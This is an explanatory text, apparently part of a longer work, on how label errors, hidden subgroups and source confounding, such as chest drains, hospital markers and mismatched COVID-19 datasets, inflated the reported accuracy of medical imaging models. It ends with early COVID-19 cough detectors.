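Radiologists, rather than report-reading software, labelled Stanford's MURA dataset of 40,561 X-rays of fingers, wrists, shoulders and other parts of the arm. They marked each examination "normal" or "abnormal" as they read it for routine care. Oakden-Rayner relabelled 714 examinations without seeing the original labels, which made it possible to count missed cases as well as false alarms.

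The original labels identified 92% of fractures and 85% of implanted hardware, such as plates and artificial joints, but only 60% of degenerative joint disease. The Stanford team told Oakden-Rayner privately that many radiologists had taken "normal" to mean normal for the patient's age, so a worn joint in an 80-year-old would count as normal. The public dataset doesn't include patients' ages, so nobody outside Stanford can check this explanation.

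The radiologists may all have answered sensibly but had different ideas of what counts as abnormal. A developer who wants to detect arthritis would need to write down a definition before labelling starts.

### A detector of chest drains

A pneumothorax is air between the lung and the chest wall, which can make the lung collapse. Doctors commonly treat it by inserting a *chest drain*, a tube that lets the air out. ChestX-ray14 gives the same label to an untreated pneumothorax, which can kill, and to one with a drain in place, which is usually much less dangerous.

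Oakden-Rayner found drains in about 80% of the images labelled as pneumothorax. Among those without a drain, the PPV was only 60%. Suppose, then, that a dataset has 100 images with the label:

- 80 have a chest drain.
- 20 have no drain, and 12 of these show a pneumothorax.
- The remaining 8 have neither a drain nor a visible pneumothorax.

A program that recognises only drains would find 80 of the 100 labelled cases, so a developer would record a sensitivity of 80%. But it would miss all 12 patients with an untreated pneumothorax, the ones an alarm could help.

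The overall PPV of 90% obscures the lower PPV of 60% for images without drains. For 90 of the 100 labels to be correct, about 78 of the 80 images with drains must count as correct, but in many of those the lung had already re-expanded and the drain was the only sign that anything had been wrong. The 60% figure is also uncertain. If it comes from the 50 relabelled images, it is based on about ten of them.

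*Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) measured this effect in a publicly available network trained on ChestX-ray14. A radiologist reviewed the network's mistakes and repeatedly found patients without drains among the pneumothorax cases it had missed. The radiologist then marked whether each pneumothorax test image showed a drain, so that the team could score the two groups separately. The AUC was 0.87 overall, 0.94 for patients with drains and 0.77 for patients without.

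The model's poor performance on the patients in most danger is an example of *hidden stratification*, in which a model does badly on a subgroup that has no label of its own and a good average score hides the problem.

The three AUCs do not fit a share of 80%. If both groups are measured against the same images without pneumothorax, the overall AUC is the average of the two, weighted by the share *d* of pneumothorax patients who have drains:

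overall AUC = *d* × 0.94 + (1 − *d*) × 0.77

A *d* of 80% gives 0.91, and getting 0.87 requires a *d* of about 59%. *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* (Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues, 2026) reports drains in 1,692 of the 2,665 pneumothorax images (63%) in the dataset's official test set. With that share, a drain detector would find 63 of 100 labelled cases instead of 80, and it would still miss every untreated patient.

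### Does the model really use the drain?

A lower score on images without drains does not prove that a model relies on drains to detect pneumothorax. Doctors are more likely to drain a large pneumothorax than a small one, so the untreated cases may be harder to see. But a drain that has worked leaves little air to see, which should make treated cases harder for a model that uses only the lung's appearance.

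*Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images* (Jiménez-Sánchez, Juodelyte and colleagues, 2022) reports the same gap in models trained on CheXpert, a Stanford collection whose labels also come from reports. Two data science students learned to recognise drains and marked them in the test images. With the largest training set, the AUC was 0.85 when all the pneumothorax patients had drains and 0.77 when none did. On ChestX-ray14, the same models had AUCs of 0.81 and 0.66. None of the comparison patients had a drain, so when all the pneumothorax patients had one, the drain alone could separate the two groups perfectly. This makes the test sensitive to the shortcut, but it exaggerates how useful the shortcut would be on a ward where patients have drains for other reasons.

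*Clinically focused multi-cohort benchmarking as a tool for external validation* found the same pattern in CheXNet, a well-known model trained on ChestX-ray14. CheXNet performed poorly on patients without chest tubes, and its performance improved as the share of patients with tubes rose. It still performed poorly on patients without tubes when the benchmark grouped them by pneumothorax size, which suggests that small, hard-to-see cases don't explain the whole gap.

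Newer models learn from images and report text rather than a fixed list of labels. *Fairness and Robustness of CLIP-Based Models for Chest X-rays* (Sourget, Restrepo and colleagues, 2025) tested six built on CLIP, which trains a program to match pictures with their descriptions. Five detected pneumothorax better in patients with drains than in those without, by 0.09 to 0.30 on a precision-based score adjusted for how rare the condition is. The sixth, CXR-CLIP, did no better than guessing at pneumothorax in the study's main test, so it had little performance for a shortcut based on drains to inflate.

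MedCLIP, one of the five, showed a much smaller gap when Pedersen and colleagues tested it. They left its image network unchanged and trained simple classifiers on the network's output, using the ChestX-ray14 labels. The AUC was 0.840 with drains and 0.812 without. But they also divided the patients without pneumothorax by whether they had a drain, so within each group the drain could not help the model tell who had pneumothorax. The small gap is therefore weak evidence that the model ignores drains.

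The team also placed classifiers at 16 earlier points in the network to see where its predictions became confident. In the last few layers, predictions for patients without pneumothorax were more confident if the patient had a drain. Earlier experiments with artificial marks on images had found small, local shortcuts at a similar depth, so Pedersen and colleagues took this as a sign of such a shortcut. However, they measured how far a prediction was from 50% in either direction, which doesn't show that drains pushed the model towards "pneumothorax".

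The drain labels were also unreliable. A program had assigned them to the images without pneumothorax, marking 46% of these images as having a drain. The team inspected five images by eye and found drains in three that the program had marked as having none. They also found a plain grey image in ChestX-ray14 and, in the Spanish collection PadChest, a skull X-ray labelled with lung diseases.

### Looking for subgroups that nobody labelled

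Oakden-Rayner and colleagues compared three ways to find hidden subgroups. In *schema completion*, an expert lists the subgroups in advance and labels them in the test set. They did this for a model that detected hip fractures with an AUC of 0.994. Its sensitivity was 98% overall but 90% for subtle fractures and 91% for one uncommon type. The dataset was high-quality, so labels that are too broad can allow hidden stratification even when they are accurate.

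A model trained on MURA's normal and abnormal labels had an overall AUC of 0.91. Its AUC was 0.98 for implanted hardware but 0.76 for degenerative disease, which the radiologists had labelled least consistently. The researchers thought the poor performance on degenerative disease would rarely harm anyone, because worn joints are seldom urgent.

The drain problem was found by *error auditing*, which means looking for patterns in a model's mistakes. This takes less work than labelling every subgroup, but the auditor has to notice the pattern. If a dangerous condition appears only twice in a test set, the auditor may miss it.

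The third way is to have software group images that the model processes similarly, then compare the groups' error rates. For pneumothorax, 84% of the images in a low-error group showed drains, compared with 17% in a high-error group, so a person comparing the two groups would have had a good chance of noticing the difference. The method did not separate the MURA subgroups usefully.

*Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) points out that grouping images by a model's internal representation may miss the feature that explains its errors, because training encourages a network to discard differences that seem irrelevant. *Beyond Metadata* (2026) addresses cases where the hospital records that would define a subgroup are missing or incomplete. Developers often have little more than age, sex and scanner type, none of which would have identified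 the patients without drains.

### Enlarged hearts missing from the reports

MIMIC-CXR, the Boston collection described earlier, also uses labels that software extracted from reports. Johnson and colleagues had a radiologist read 687 of the reports and compared the radiologist's labels with the software's. The software found 91% of the mentions of cardiomegaly. But only 38% of the reports it labeled "No Finding" were labeled correctly, although the sample contained more abnormalities than usual.

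Software can still misread a clear negative statement. *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (Rafferty and Rajan, 2025) reproduces a Boston report that ends "No focal consolidation to suggest pneumonia", but the image is labeled positive for pneumonia. Developers can fix such errors with better software.

In an August 2026 audit, *When Repository Labels Are Not Image-Level Truth*, Agudelo-Londoño, Pino-Román and colleagues found a different problem by having radiologists look at the Boston images themselves, with the reports available. Half of the 2,160 examinations in their sample showed an enlarged heart. The dataset's labels were positive for only 14 of those 1,080, or 1.3%, even though the team counted uncertain labels as positive.

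Of the 1,066 misses, 1,011 (94.8%) came from reports that did not mention an enlarged heart, and 55 came from reports that explicitly ruled one out. Agreement was better for fluid around the lungs, with a kappa of 0.32 compared with 0.01 for enlarged hearts. The team suggests that doctors writing for acute care concentrate on the immediate question and leave out stable or long-standing findings.

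The labels cannot have found only 1.3% of enlarged hearts across the whole dataset. Johnson and colleagues report that 39,094 examinations have a positive label for cardiomegaly, and 14 of the 16 positive labels in the audit were correct. If the same share were correct throughout, a 1.3% detection rate would imply about 2.6 million examinations with an enlarged heart, but the dataset has only 227,827 examinations.

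The sample was far from typical. The team included only hospital inpatients who had not been transferred to intensive care and were well enough for a standard X-ray away from the bedside. Of the 2,160 examinations, 1,998 (92.5%) had the label "No Finding", compared with 33% in the full collection. Only 0.7% had a positive label for cardiomegaly (an enlarged heart), compared with 17.2% in the full collection.

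The audit also found enlarged hearts in 979 of the 1,998 "No Finding" examinations. The share is close to half because the team selected the sample so that half the examinations would be positive. They drew it from 14,200 re-read examinations, and if the 1,080 with enlarged hearts were the only ones in that larger group, the true share there was nearer 8%. Even at that rate, a model would learn to treat a substantial number of patients with enlarged hearts as healthy.

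The team trained a model on a similar set of expert labels, and it reached an AUC of 0.853 on held-out patients. They did not train a second model on the original labels for comparison, because those labels had almost no positive cases in this group. The audit therefore shows that the original labels were wrong for these patients, but not how much correcting them would improve a model.

### Cleaning labels with language models

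Language models extract labels from medical text much better than the rule-based methods used in 2017. Yamagishi, Takamatsu and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-5.4 to relabel CT-RATE, a large public set of chest CT scans, from 24,434 reports (*Large Language Model–Assisted Cleaning of Report-Derived Labels*, 2026). The new labels agreed with the old ones in 96.4% of about 440,000 comparisons, one for each of 18 abnormalities in each report.

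The original labels and GPT-5.4's agreed well in nearly all categories, but for enlarged lymph nodes the kappa was only 0.31. Some reports appeared to have been originally labelled as showing disease just because they mentioned a small lymph node. Among the lymph node disagreements that radiologists reviewed, only one label fitted the report in 99 cases, and it was GPT-5.4's in 91 of them. For the other categories, it was GPT-5.4's in 72 of 97. A majority vote of three language models matched radiologists' labels for 100 random reports slightly better than GPT-5.4 alone did, and better than the original labels did.

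The radiologists in this study judged the labels against the reports, not the scans. GPT-5.4 was also instructed to mark any finding the report did not mention as absent. That is a reasonable way to summarise a report, but it would not have helped with the Boston heart cases. In all 1,066 missed cases, the report either denied the finding or left it out, so even a perfect reading of the text would have produced the same wrong answer. Language models can correct the emphysema labels because the reports include the words "under the skin". A person or a model has to look at the image to catch findings that the report does not mention.

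### A commercial model with labels for drains

*Do comprehensive deep learning algorithms suffer from hidden stratification?* (Seah, Tang and colleagues, 2021) offers the best evidence that developers can avoid the drain problem. The study tested Annalise CXR, a commercial program from the Australian company Annalise.ai. Its developers had trained it to recognise 124 findings, including chest drains. Training a model to report drains and pneumothorax separately can help it learn to distinguish them.

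The test set had 2,557 examinations, 57% from a private Australian radiology provider and the rest from the Boston collection. Three chest radiologists independently labelled each examination. They could consult the patient's reports, earlier and later X-rays, and any CT reports. A statistical method then combined their labels. The team decided that a fall in AUC of more than 0.05 would matter clinically.

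The AUC for an ordinary pneumothorax was 0.981 overall and 0.986 in patients without a drain. For a *tension pneumothorax*, in which trapped air pushes the heart and windpipe to one side, it was 0.997 overall and 0.998 without a drain. The confidence interval for the 65 ordinary cases without drains ran from 0.979 to 0.992, well above the 0.77 that Oakden-Rayner and colleagues had measured in the older model.

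The biggest drop, to 0.968, was for ordinary pneumothorax in patients lying down or propped up. Of the four characteristics tested, only position was not among the 124 labelled findings. Seah and colleagues treat this as circumstantial support for detailed labelling, but also note that a pneumothorax is harder to see when the patient is lying down.

Annalise.ai funded the study, and nine of the eleven authors were employed by the company or on secondment to it. One of them was also one of the radiologists who labelled the test set. Oakden-Rayner, who had first described the drain problem, was a co-author and declared no competing interests. The test patients came from the same population as the training patients, though no individual was in both groups.

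Seah and colleagues also did not train a version of the program without the extra labels, so the cause of the good result is unclear. More data, better images or more accurate pneumothorax labels could each have contributed, and the paper does not describe who assigned the training labels. Another option is to remove the shortcut from the training images. *Deep Learning-based Diagnosis and Localization of Pneumothorax on Portable Supine Chest X-ray* describes two systems whose developers left out every image with a drain and drew boxes around the pneumothorax in the rest. Both reached an AUC above 0.94. *Pneumothorax detection in chest radiographs* describes a prototype that learned from outlines of the detached edge of the lung, which mark where the pneumothorax is.

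*Diagnostic accuracy of a commercially available deep-learning algorithm in supine chest radiographs* also tested Annalise CXR, using a better reference standard, CT. It used 1,404 X-rays of injured patients lying on their backs, all of whom had a CT scan within 24 hours. The program was better than the radiologists' original reports at finding pneumothorax, even though it had done worst in this position before. The radiologists were better at finding fractures of the collarbone, shoulder blade and upper arm.

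Detailed labels did not remove every hidden subgroup. The company's staff later tested how well a newer version of the program judged the position of tubes and catheters (Tang, Seah and colleagues, 2023, *Analysis of Line and Tube Detection Performance*). It detected each main type of device almost perfectly, with AUCs above 0.99, but was less good at judging whether a device was in the right place, especially for thin catheters that enter through a vein in the arm. It failed to flag ten badly placed breathing tubes. All ten patients also had another tube or an endoscope in the gullet, a combination for which the test had no separate category.

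## COVID-19 detectors built from mismatched chest images

During 2020, researchers proposed hundreds of models to detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays and CT scans, many with reported accuracy above 90%. Many teams took images of COVID-19 patients from one source and images of everyone else from another. Two years earlier, a study of pneumonia had shown that a model can exploit differences between hospitals.

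### A pneumonia model that could recognise the hospital

*Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) used 158,323 chest X-rays from three American sources. The NIH hospital supplied 112,120 (the ChestX-ray14 collection), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York supplied 42,396, and Indiana University's network supplied 3,807. According to the labels, which all came from radiologists' reports, 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images showed pneumonia, compared with 1.2% at the NIH and 1.0% in Indiana.

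The gap probably has two causes. Most of the Mount Sinai X-rays came from portable machines, which hospitals use for patients too unstable to travel to the radiology department. The software that labelled the X-rays also counted pneumonia as present when a radiologist had mentioned it only as a possibility.

The team trained one model on NIH images, one on Mount Sinai images and one on both, then measured each model's AUC on patients it had not seen:

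| Training images | New patients from the training source | The other large hospital | Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.802 | 0.717 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.931 | Not applicable | 0.815 |

In three of the five comparisons with an outside hospital, the model did significantly worse there than where it was trained. The two exceptions were the single-hospital models tested in Indiana, where there were only 39 pneumonia cases, too few to detect a modest fall in performance.

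The 0.931 is odd because the same model scored only 0.805 on the Mount Sinai patients alone and 0.733 on the NIH patients alone. The AUC measures how often the model ranks a patient with pneumonia above one without it. Given the hospitals' pneumonia rates, about 73% of these pairs consist of a Mount Sinai patient with pneumonia and an NIH patient without it, and a model can rank all of them correctly by recognising the hospital. Zech and colleagues confirmed this by ignoring the images and ranking patients by their hospital's pneumonia rate, which gave an AUC of 0.861.

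A separate network correctly identified the hospital for 99.95% of the NIH images and 99.98% of the Mount Sinai images. The metal tokens that technicians place beside the patient to mark left or right were a strong clue, but the network could identify the hospital without them. When the team divided NIH images into 49 regions, an average of 36 regions per image were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty. Another network made no errors separating Mount Sinai's portable X-rays taken in the emergency department from those taken on the wards. The researchers discovered only afterwards that the two departments used machines from different manufacturers, and that the archive held the emergency images with black and white reversed.

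To test whether differences in prevalence caused the problem, the team built training sets with 10,000 patients from each hospital and an overall pneumonia rate of 5%. They varied only how the cases were split between the hospitals. When the two hospitals had equal rates, the model scored 0.739 on new patients from those hospitals and 0.732 in Indiana. When Mount Sinai had a rate of 9.9% and the NIH 0.1%, the score at the two hospitals rose to 0.899 and the Indiana score fell to 0.641. The evidence for the fall in Indiana is weaker than the evidence for the rise, because the confidence intervals of the two Indiana scores overlap.

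Pooling data from the two hospitals did not clearly make the original model worse. The model trained on both hospitals scored higher in Indiana than the models trained on only one. But its score at the hospitals it was trained on greatly overstated how well it would work in Indiana.

Other models have performed well on images from a new hospital. *CheXternal* (2021) used 420 X-rays from the NIH to test eight models trained at Stanford, and found that they performed about as well as radiologists or better. The paper suggests that larger and better public datasets may explain the difference from the 2018 result. The risk that a model will fail on another hospital's images grows with the strength of the link between an image's source and its label, and in many COVID-19 datasets that link was perfect.

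### One source for COVID-19 and another for everything else

At the start of the pandemic there were no large archives of COVID-19 X-rays. According to the survey *Deep Learning Approaches for Detecting COVID-19 From Chest X-Ray Images*, the public collection that developers cited most was the COVID-19 Image Data Collection, which gathered images from scientific publications and websites. For comparison images, many developers used older collections such as ChestX-ray14. These X-rays were taken before the virus existed, so their negative labels were certain to be correct. But any difference between the collections, such as the machines, the file compression or the patients' ages, now also distinguished the COVID-19 images from the negative ones.

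If all the positive images come from source A and all the negative ones from source B, "has COVID-19" and "comes from source A" are the same label. A model that recognises the source will score as well as one that recognises the disease, even on held-out images. Giving some patients more weight does not help, because neither source has both positive and negative images. At Mount Sinai, by contrast, two thirds of the X-rays had no pneumonia label, so a model that only recognised the hospital would still make many mistakes.

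*AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* calls this arrangement "worst-case confounding". Unsupervised domain adaptation, a popular remedy that trains a model to ignore differences between the sources, does not work here because the model would also have to ignore the disease.

*Deep Learning Models May Spuriously Classify Covid-19 from X-ray Images* (2021) compared 655 X-rays of COVID-19 patients with 1,069 X-rays of pneumonia from before the pandemic. For most of the images, the model's classification depended on areas outside the lungs. Maguolo and Nanni removed the lungs from the X-rays they used. Without the lungs, their models could still tell two public collections apart with an AUC between 0.92 and almost 1.00, and could still "diagnose" COVID-19 with an AUC of 0.68.

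### How one team traced the shortcuts

Alex DeGrave, Joseph Janizek and Su-In Lee of the University of Washington, who wrote *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, built detectors in the way that recent papers had described and then investigated what the models had learned. They assembled two datasets:

| Dataset | COVID-19 images | Comparison images |
|---|---|---|
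| Mixed sources | 408 from 262 patients, collected from publications and websites | 112,120 from 30,805 patients at the NIH hospital |
| Valencia region, Spain | 1,596 from 1,015 patients at several hospitals | 96,270 from 63,939 patients at one hospital |

The mixed dataset imitates the datasets used to build the published detectors. The Valencia dataset was meant to be fairer, because one research team released both halves and all the patients came from one region. The researchers split the data by patient and set aside a tenth of the mixed dataset's COVID-19 images, about 41, for testing.

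Models trained on the mixed dataset did very well on held-out images from it, but their performance fell by half on the Valencia images. Models trained on the Valencia images also scored high on that dataset and low on the mixed one. The Valencia data was still confounded, even though its images all came from one region, because the comparison images came from a single hospital and an earlier period, while the COVID-19 images came from several hospitals during the pandemic.

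Allen School (2021), a university news article, says that the models' accuracy fell by half. This probably means that they lost half of their margin above chance, because the study measures performance by AUC, where chance is 0.5. A literal halving would make a nearly perfect model no better than a coin toss. On the more likely reading, an AUC of 1.0 would fall to 0.75, and the model would still rank patients better than chance, but far less well than its developers had reported.

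The team tested two other explanations for the fall. One was that complex models might be more prone to learning shortcuts, but two simpler models had the same gap. The other was that the COVID-19 images in publications might show more obvious disease than those in Valencia, where a positive label required only a laboratory test. The gap remained when the researchers relabelled the Valencia images to count as positive only those in which a radiologist had seen signs of COVID-19.

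They then used *saliency maps*, which estimate how much each pixel contributes to a model's output. Their method gradually blends a comparison X-ray into the patient's X-ray and tracks how the output changes. Some maps highlighted the lungs, as a doctor would hope, but others highlighted the diaphragm, the corners of the image, arrows added for publication, or the letters that mark the patient's left or right side.

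A saliency map shows where a model finds its evidence, but often not what the evidence is. To learn more, the team trained image-generating networks to turn COVID-19-negative X-rays into convincing positive ones, and the reverse. A second set of networks tried to tell the altered images from real ones, which pushed the generators to reproduce every visible difference between the groups. The generators added or removed cloudiness in the lungs, a real sign of the disease, but also changed the side markers and the brightness of the image borders. The detectors reliably put the altered images in their new class, so they must have relied on something the generators changed. Since real and spurious features changed together, this experiment could not separate their effects.

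Editing one feature at a time could. DeGrave and colleagues swapped the side markers between a positive and a negative image and compared the effect with swapping 1,000 random patches of the same size. They measured changes in the log odds, the logarithm of the chance of disease divided by the chance of no disease:

- The negative image's log odds rose by 13.85 when it received the marker from the positive image, which multiplies the odds of COVID-19 by about a million. Four of the 1,000 random patches had a larger effect.
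- The positive image's log odds fell by 5.63 when it received the other marker, which divides the odds by about 280. No random patch had a larger effect.
- In a separate test, moving the shoulders and collarbones of a negative image to the top corners raised its log odds by 6.57, which multiplies the odds by about 700. Four random patches did more.

The shoulders mattered because they tended to be at the upper edge of the COVID-19 images and slightly lower in the others. These figures show that a letter on the film could influence a detector more than almost anything else in the picture. But they describe individual images, so they do not show how often a marker or a shoulder would change a diagnosis.

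### Shortcuts that also work at the next hospital

Testing a model at a new hospital, known as external validation, doesn't reveal shortcuts that also work there. A likely example is the X-ray's *projection*, the direction the beam takes through the body. As *Developing medical imaging AI for emerging infectious diseases* explains, severely ill COVID-19 patients are usually X-rayed lying down, from front to back, while healthier patients are X-rayed standing, from back to front. Many hospitals do this for practical reasons. A model that recognised the projection could therefore predict severe illness at many hospitals without detecting lung damage.

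DeGrave and colleagues trained networks to predict the projection and the patient's sex, and the networks predicted both well on images from new hospitals. The difference in shoulder position also appeared in both of their datasets. Shortcuts may therefore also explain some of the performance that the detectors kept on another dataset.

The team concluded that only a minority of the models' performance reflected genuine signs of COVID-19. They reasoned that half of the performance was lost because some shortcuts failed to transfer, and that shortcuts that did transfer explained part of the rest. This is plausible, but the researchers did not measure how much the transferred shortcuts contributed, and they could not rule out every other cause of the initial fall. That uncertainty is one reason later stages of testing examine how a model performs in actual care.

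### What reviewers found in the first year's papers

A systematic review of machine learning for COVID-19 imaging covered papers and preprints from 1 January to 3 October 2020 and found 2,212 studies, of which 415 appeared relevant from their titles and abstracts. The reviewers read these in full, excluded those that did not document their methods adequately, and examined the remaining 62 in detail. They judged none of the models fit for clinical use.

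Of the 62 papers, 55 were rated at high risk of bias in at least one of four areas: the choice of patients, the inputs to the model, the labels and the analysis. For the other seven, the risk was unclear in at least one area. Forty-eight papers used only internal validation. Sixteen took their comparison images from a collection of pneumonia X-rays of children aged one to five, often without mentioning the patients' ages. A model trained to separate those images from images of adults with COVID-19 could do so by telling children from adults.

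One paper reported external validation of its model on a dataset that contained both of the model's training collections. The developers had not realised this, so the reported score came partly from images used in training.

Many developers hoped to improve on PCR, a laboratory test that missed some infections, but they also used PCR results as their labels. Whenever a model correctly identified an infection that PCR had missed, the scoring would count it as a false alarm. Accuracy calculated this way cannot show that a model is better than PCR.

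The reviewers judged the papers' methods and did not run the models on new patients, so a model they rejected might still have worked. They also excluded studies with incomplete descriptions, including some from respected journals, so the 62 they kept are unlikely to be an unusually careless group. Of the 215 deep-learning papers that failed the documentation check, 61% did not adequately explain how the developers chose the final model, and 58% did not adequately describe how they processed the images.

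*Prediction models for diagnosis and prognosis of covid-19* (Wynants, Van Calster and colleagues, 2020) is a "living" review of models that used any kind of patient data, which the team updated as new studies appeared. *Predicting COVID-19 mortality with electronic medical records* describes a version covering 145 models, in which the team rated all 50 models for predicting severity as "poorly reported, highly biased, and overly optimistic". One of the 50 used the CT scans of 27 patients to predict death, with a reported AUC of 0.90 (95% confidence interval 0.87 to 0.93). With so few patients, the interval should have been about four times as wide.

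### Merged and copied datasets

The imaging review used the term "Frankenstein datasets" for datasets assembled from other datasets and released under a new name. The compilers of one such dataset combined several sources without noticing that one of them already contained another. A developer who trains a model on one of the sources and tests it on the combined dataset will be testing partly on the training images.

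Suppose a model correctly classifies 70% of new images and 99% of the images it was trained on. If 300 of the 1,000 images in its supposedly external test set are duplicates of training images, its measured accuracy will be 78.7%, and a reader couldn't tell from that score alone that anything was wrong.

Inconsistent names make duplicates harder to spot. Some studies called the COVID-19 Image Data Collection the "Montreal database collection", according to *Deep Learning Approaches for Detecting COVID-19 From Chest X-Ray Images*, and DeGrave and colleagues called it "GitHub-COVID". A reader who saw all three names could reasonably mistake them for three independent sources.

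The problem extends well beyond COVID-19. Jiménez-Sánchez, Avlona and colleagues (2024), in *Copycats*, searched Kaggle, a website where anyone can upload a dataset, for copies of popular medical image collections:

| Original collection | Copies on Kaggle | Size of original | Total size of copies | Copies that state a licence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChestX-ray14 | 47 | 42 GB | 654.6 GB | 59.6% |
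| MIMIC-CXR | 13 | 554.2 GB | 62.1 GB | 46.2% |
| HAM10000 (skin lesions) | 141 | 3 GB | 468.4 GB | 42.6% |

The count includes cropped or otherwise altered versions and a few trained models, so not every entry is an exact duplicate. Some versions are useful, such as smaller chest X-rays for researchers with ordinary computers. But people who make copies often keep only the images and disease labels, and discard the patient identifiers, ages and scanner details. A developer then cannot reliably split the data by patient, and will find it hard to check whether a model has learned to recognise the scanner.

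Datasets can lose their documentation when people copy them to Kaggle. PhysioNet, the original host of the Boston collection MIMIC-CXR, requires users to accept a data use agreement and keeps detailed documentation, but only three of the 13 Kaggle copies had any description. Kaggle gives each dataset a "usability" score, which includes credit for stating how often the dataset will be updated, even if the answer is "never". Jiménez-Sánchez and colleagues found problems even in datasets that scored 100%.

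Some of the missing information was never available. Rafferty and Rajan note that most public chest X-ray datasets do not document exposure settings or how the images were processed before release, although differences in contrast and resolution can reveal which collection an image came from. In *Copycats*, only six of the ten original medical datasets clearly identified which images belonged to which patient. *Copycats* recommends that sharing platforms appoint data stewards and check new submissions, as PhysioNet's editors already do. It acknowledges that this would require paid staff, because dataset creators have little time to maintain their work and get little reward for doing so.

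### Detectors tested on incoming patients

A few teams did test COVID-19 detectors *prospectively*, on patients who arrived after the model was finished. Sun, Peng and colleagues (2021), in *A Prospective Observational Study to Investigate Performance*, installed theirs in the records system of 12 hospitals in Minnesota in November 2020. The model's AUC fell as the tests became more realistic:

| Test | AUC |
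|---|---|
| Public collections, with positives and negatives from different sources | Above 0.95 |
| The same hospital system, July 2020 | 0.80 |
| Indiana University hospitals | 0.76 |
| Emory University hospitals | 0.72 |
| Live use in the 12 hospitals, January to March 2021 | 0.70 |

Sun and colleagues called the score on the public collections unrealistic. Their software cut away everything outside the lungs in each X-ray, so side markers and shoulders probably don't explain the score. The texture and brightness of the lungs may still have revealed the source, since most parts of the NIH images were enough to identify that hospital in the 2018 study. The public COVID-19 cases may also have been more severe, and the model was better at detecting severe disease.

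The live test was also demanding because it included only patients whose COVID-19 status was unknown or who had previously tested negative, and only 258 of its 5,335 X-rays came from people with the disease. The AUC changed little over the study. The model had learned to detect COVID-19 better than chance, but when comparing a patient who had the disease with one who didn't, it still ranked about three in ten pairs in the wrong order.

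A test in Glasgow gave a better result. *Development and prospective validation of COVID-19 chest X-ray screening model* used 3,289 X-rays from emergency patients between June and September 2020, 249 of them from people with COVID-19. The paper's own model, CovIx, had an AUC of 0.86. At the chosen threshold, its sensitivity was 55% and its positive predictive value was 40%, or about 137 cases found, 112 missed and 205 false alarms.

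The Glasgow researchers also tested two well-known models developed elsewhere. DeepCOVID-XR had an AUC of 0.65 and found only 7% of the COVID-19 cases. COVID-Net had an AUC of 0.54, close to guessing. Its sensitivity was 99%, but its positive predictive value was 7%, about the same as the share of patients who had COVID-19, so it must have flagged nearly everyone. CovIx had the advantage of being tested by its own developers. Different thresholds would have changed the other models' sensitivities, but not their AUCs, which were much lower than CovIx's.

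Performance can also hold steady across hospitals when it starts from a realistic level. *A Generalizable Artificial Intelligence Model for COVID-19 Classification Task* (2022) reports AUCs between 0.79 and 0.82 on four clinical datasets, using the same threshold for each. The model still missed about half of the patients with COVID-19, and it was tested on existing images rather than prospectively. Performance can vary even within one institution. In *Impact of retraining and data partitions* (2024), Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues found that a model had an AUC of 0.76 on one set of patients and 0.67 on another from the same institution.

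The best result in live use came from detecting pneumonia rather than COVID-19. *Diagnostic Performance of a Deep Learning Model* tested a pneumonia detector at a national COVID-19 screening facility, where it reached an AUC of 0.95 against a reference standard set by two senior radiologists. The detector's developers had started with ChestX-ray14 and then adjusted the model using more than 4,000 X-rays from their own institution. Radiologists can see pneumonia in an X-ray, but a person can have COVID-19 with clear lungs. The hospital used the model to move abnormal X-rays up the radiologists' queue, which did not require identifying the virus.

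A pneumonia detector passed a live test, and CovIx did fairly well at recognising COVID-19 itself, but neither could replace a PCR test. This may be partly because chest X-rays don't contain enough information. Better datasets would remove false confidence in such models but wouldn't necessarily make the models good.

### Did the emergency justify the shortcuts in data collection?

The early teams had reason to work quickly. Hospitals were short of PCR tests, and Sun and colleagues cite early studies that put PCR's sensitivity at about 70%. A reliable X-ray reading could have helped doctors decide whom to isolate, and many patients were having X-rays anyway. Few researchers outside hospitals could get COVID-19 images except from publications, and sharing those images let work begin within weeks.

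That justifies building a first model from whatever was available, but not presenting a high score on mismatched images as evidence that the model could diagnose COVID-19. Developers could have foreseen the weakness from the 2018 study, and some checks for it required little work. They could hide the lungs and see whether the model still worked, or train a second model to identify each image's source.

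Better comparison patients soon became available too. In July 2020 alone, the Minnesota hospitals took 1,777 X-rays of people with confirmed COVID-19 and 5,228 of people who had tested negative. A team with access to such a hospital system could have tested its model on both groups from the same place and month. Others could have looked for a hospital partner or described their results as preliminary. Teams could also have improved their labels. *Assessing clinical applicability of COVID-19 detection in chest radiography with deep learning* found that using radiologists' annotations in training substantially reduced dataset bias and brought the model's performance close to that of radiologists.

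The direct harm to patients was probably small. DeGrave told the Allen School that clinical use of the detectors was likely "rare or nonexistent", since doctors usually relied on PCR. At least one model, COVID-Net, reached several hospitals, though it is unclear whether they used it for care or only for research. The greater loss was the effort researchers put into models nobody could safely use, when they might have helped to collect better data.

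The practice continued after the first wave, when urgency could no longer explain it. *Artificial intelligence for chest radiography*, a 2026 overview, still warns about poorly documented "remix" datasets and classes drawn from different sources. *COVID-19 Pneumonia Diagnosis Using Medical Images*, which covers variants that appeared years after the first wave, reports a sensitivity above 98% on a collection of 87,231 patients from 19 countries. It presents that variety as a reason to expect the model to work widely. But images from 19 countries offer little protection against source confounding unless the same hospitals supply patients both with and without COVID-19.

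## The first COVID-19 cough detectors and their volunteer recordings

In September 2020, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) reported that software could recognise COVID-19 from a cough recorded on a phone, even in people without symptoms. Developers of X-ray detectors could search hospital archives, but hospitals do not routinely record coughs, so developers of cough detectors asked the public for recordings. They usually relied on the volunteers to say whether they were infected.

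### The MIT model

*COVID-19 Artificial Intelligence Diagnosis Using Only Cough Recordings* (Laguarta, Hueto and Subirana, 2020) describes a website that collected coughs in April and May 2020. Volunteers coughed about three times each and answered ten multiple-choice questions about themselves, their symptoms and any diagnosis. The team accepted diagnoses from official tests, doctors' evaluations and volunteers' own assessments as labels.

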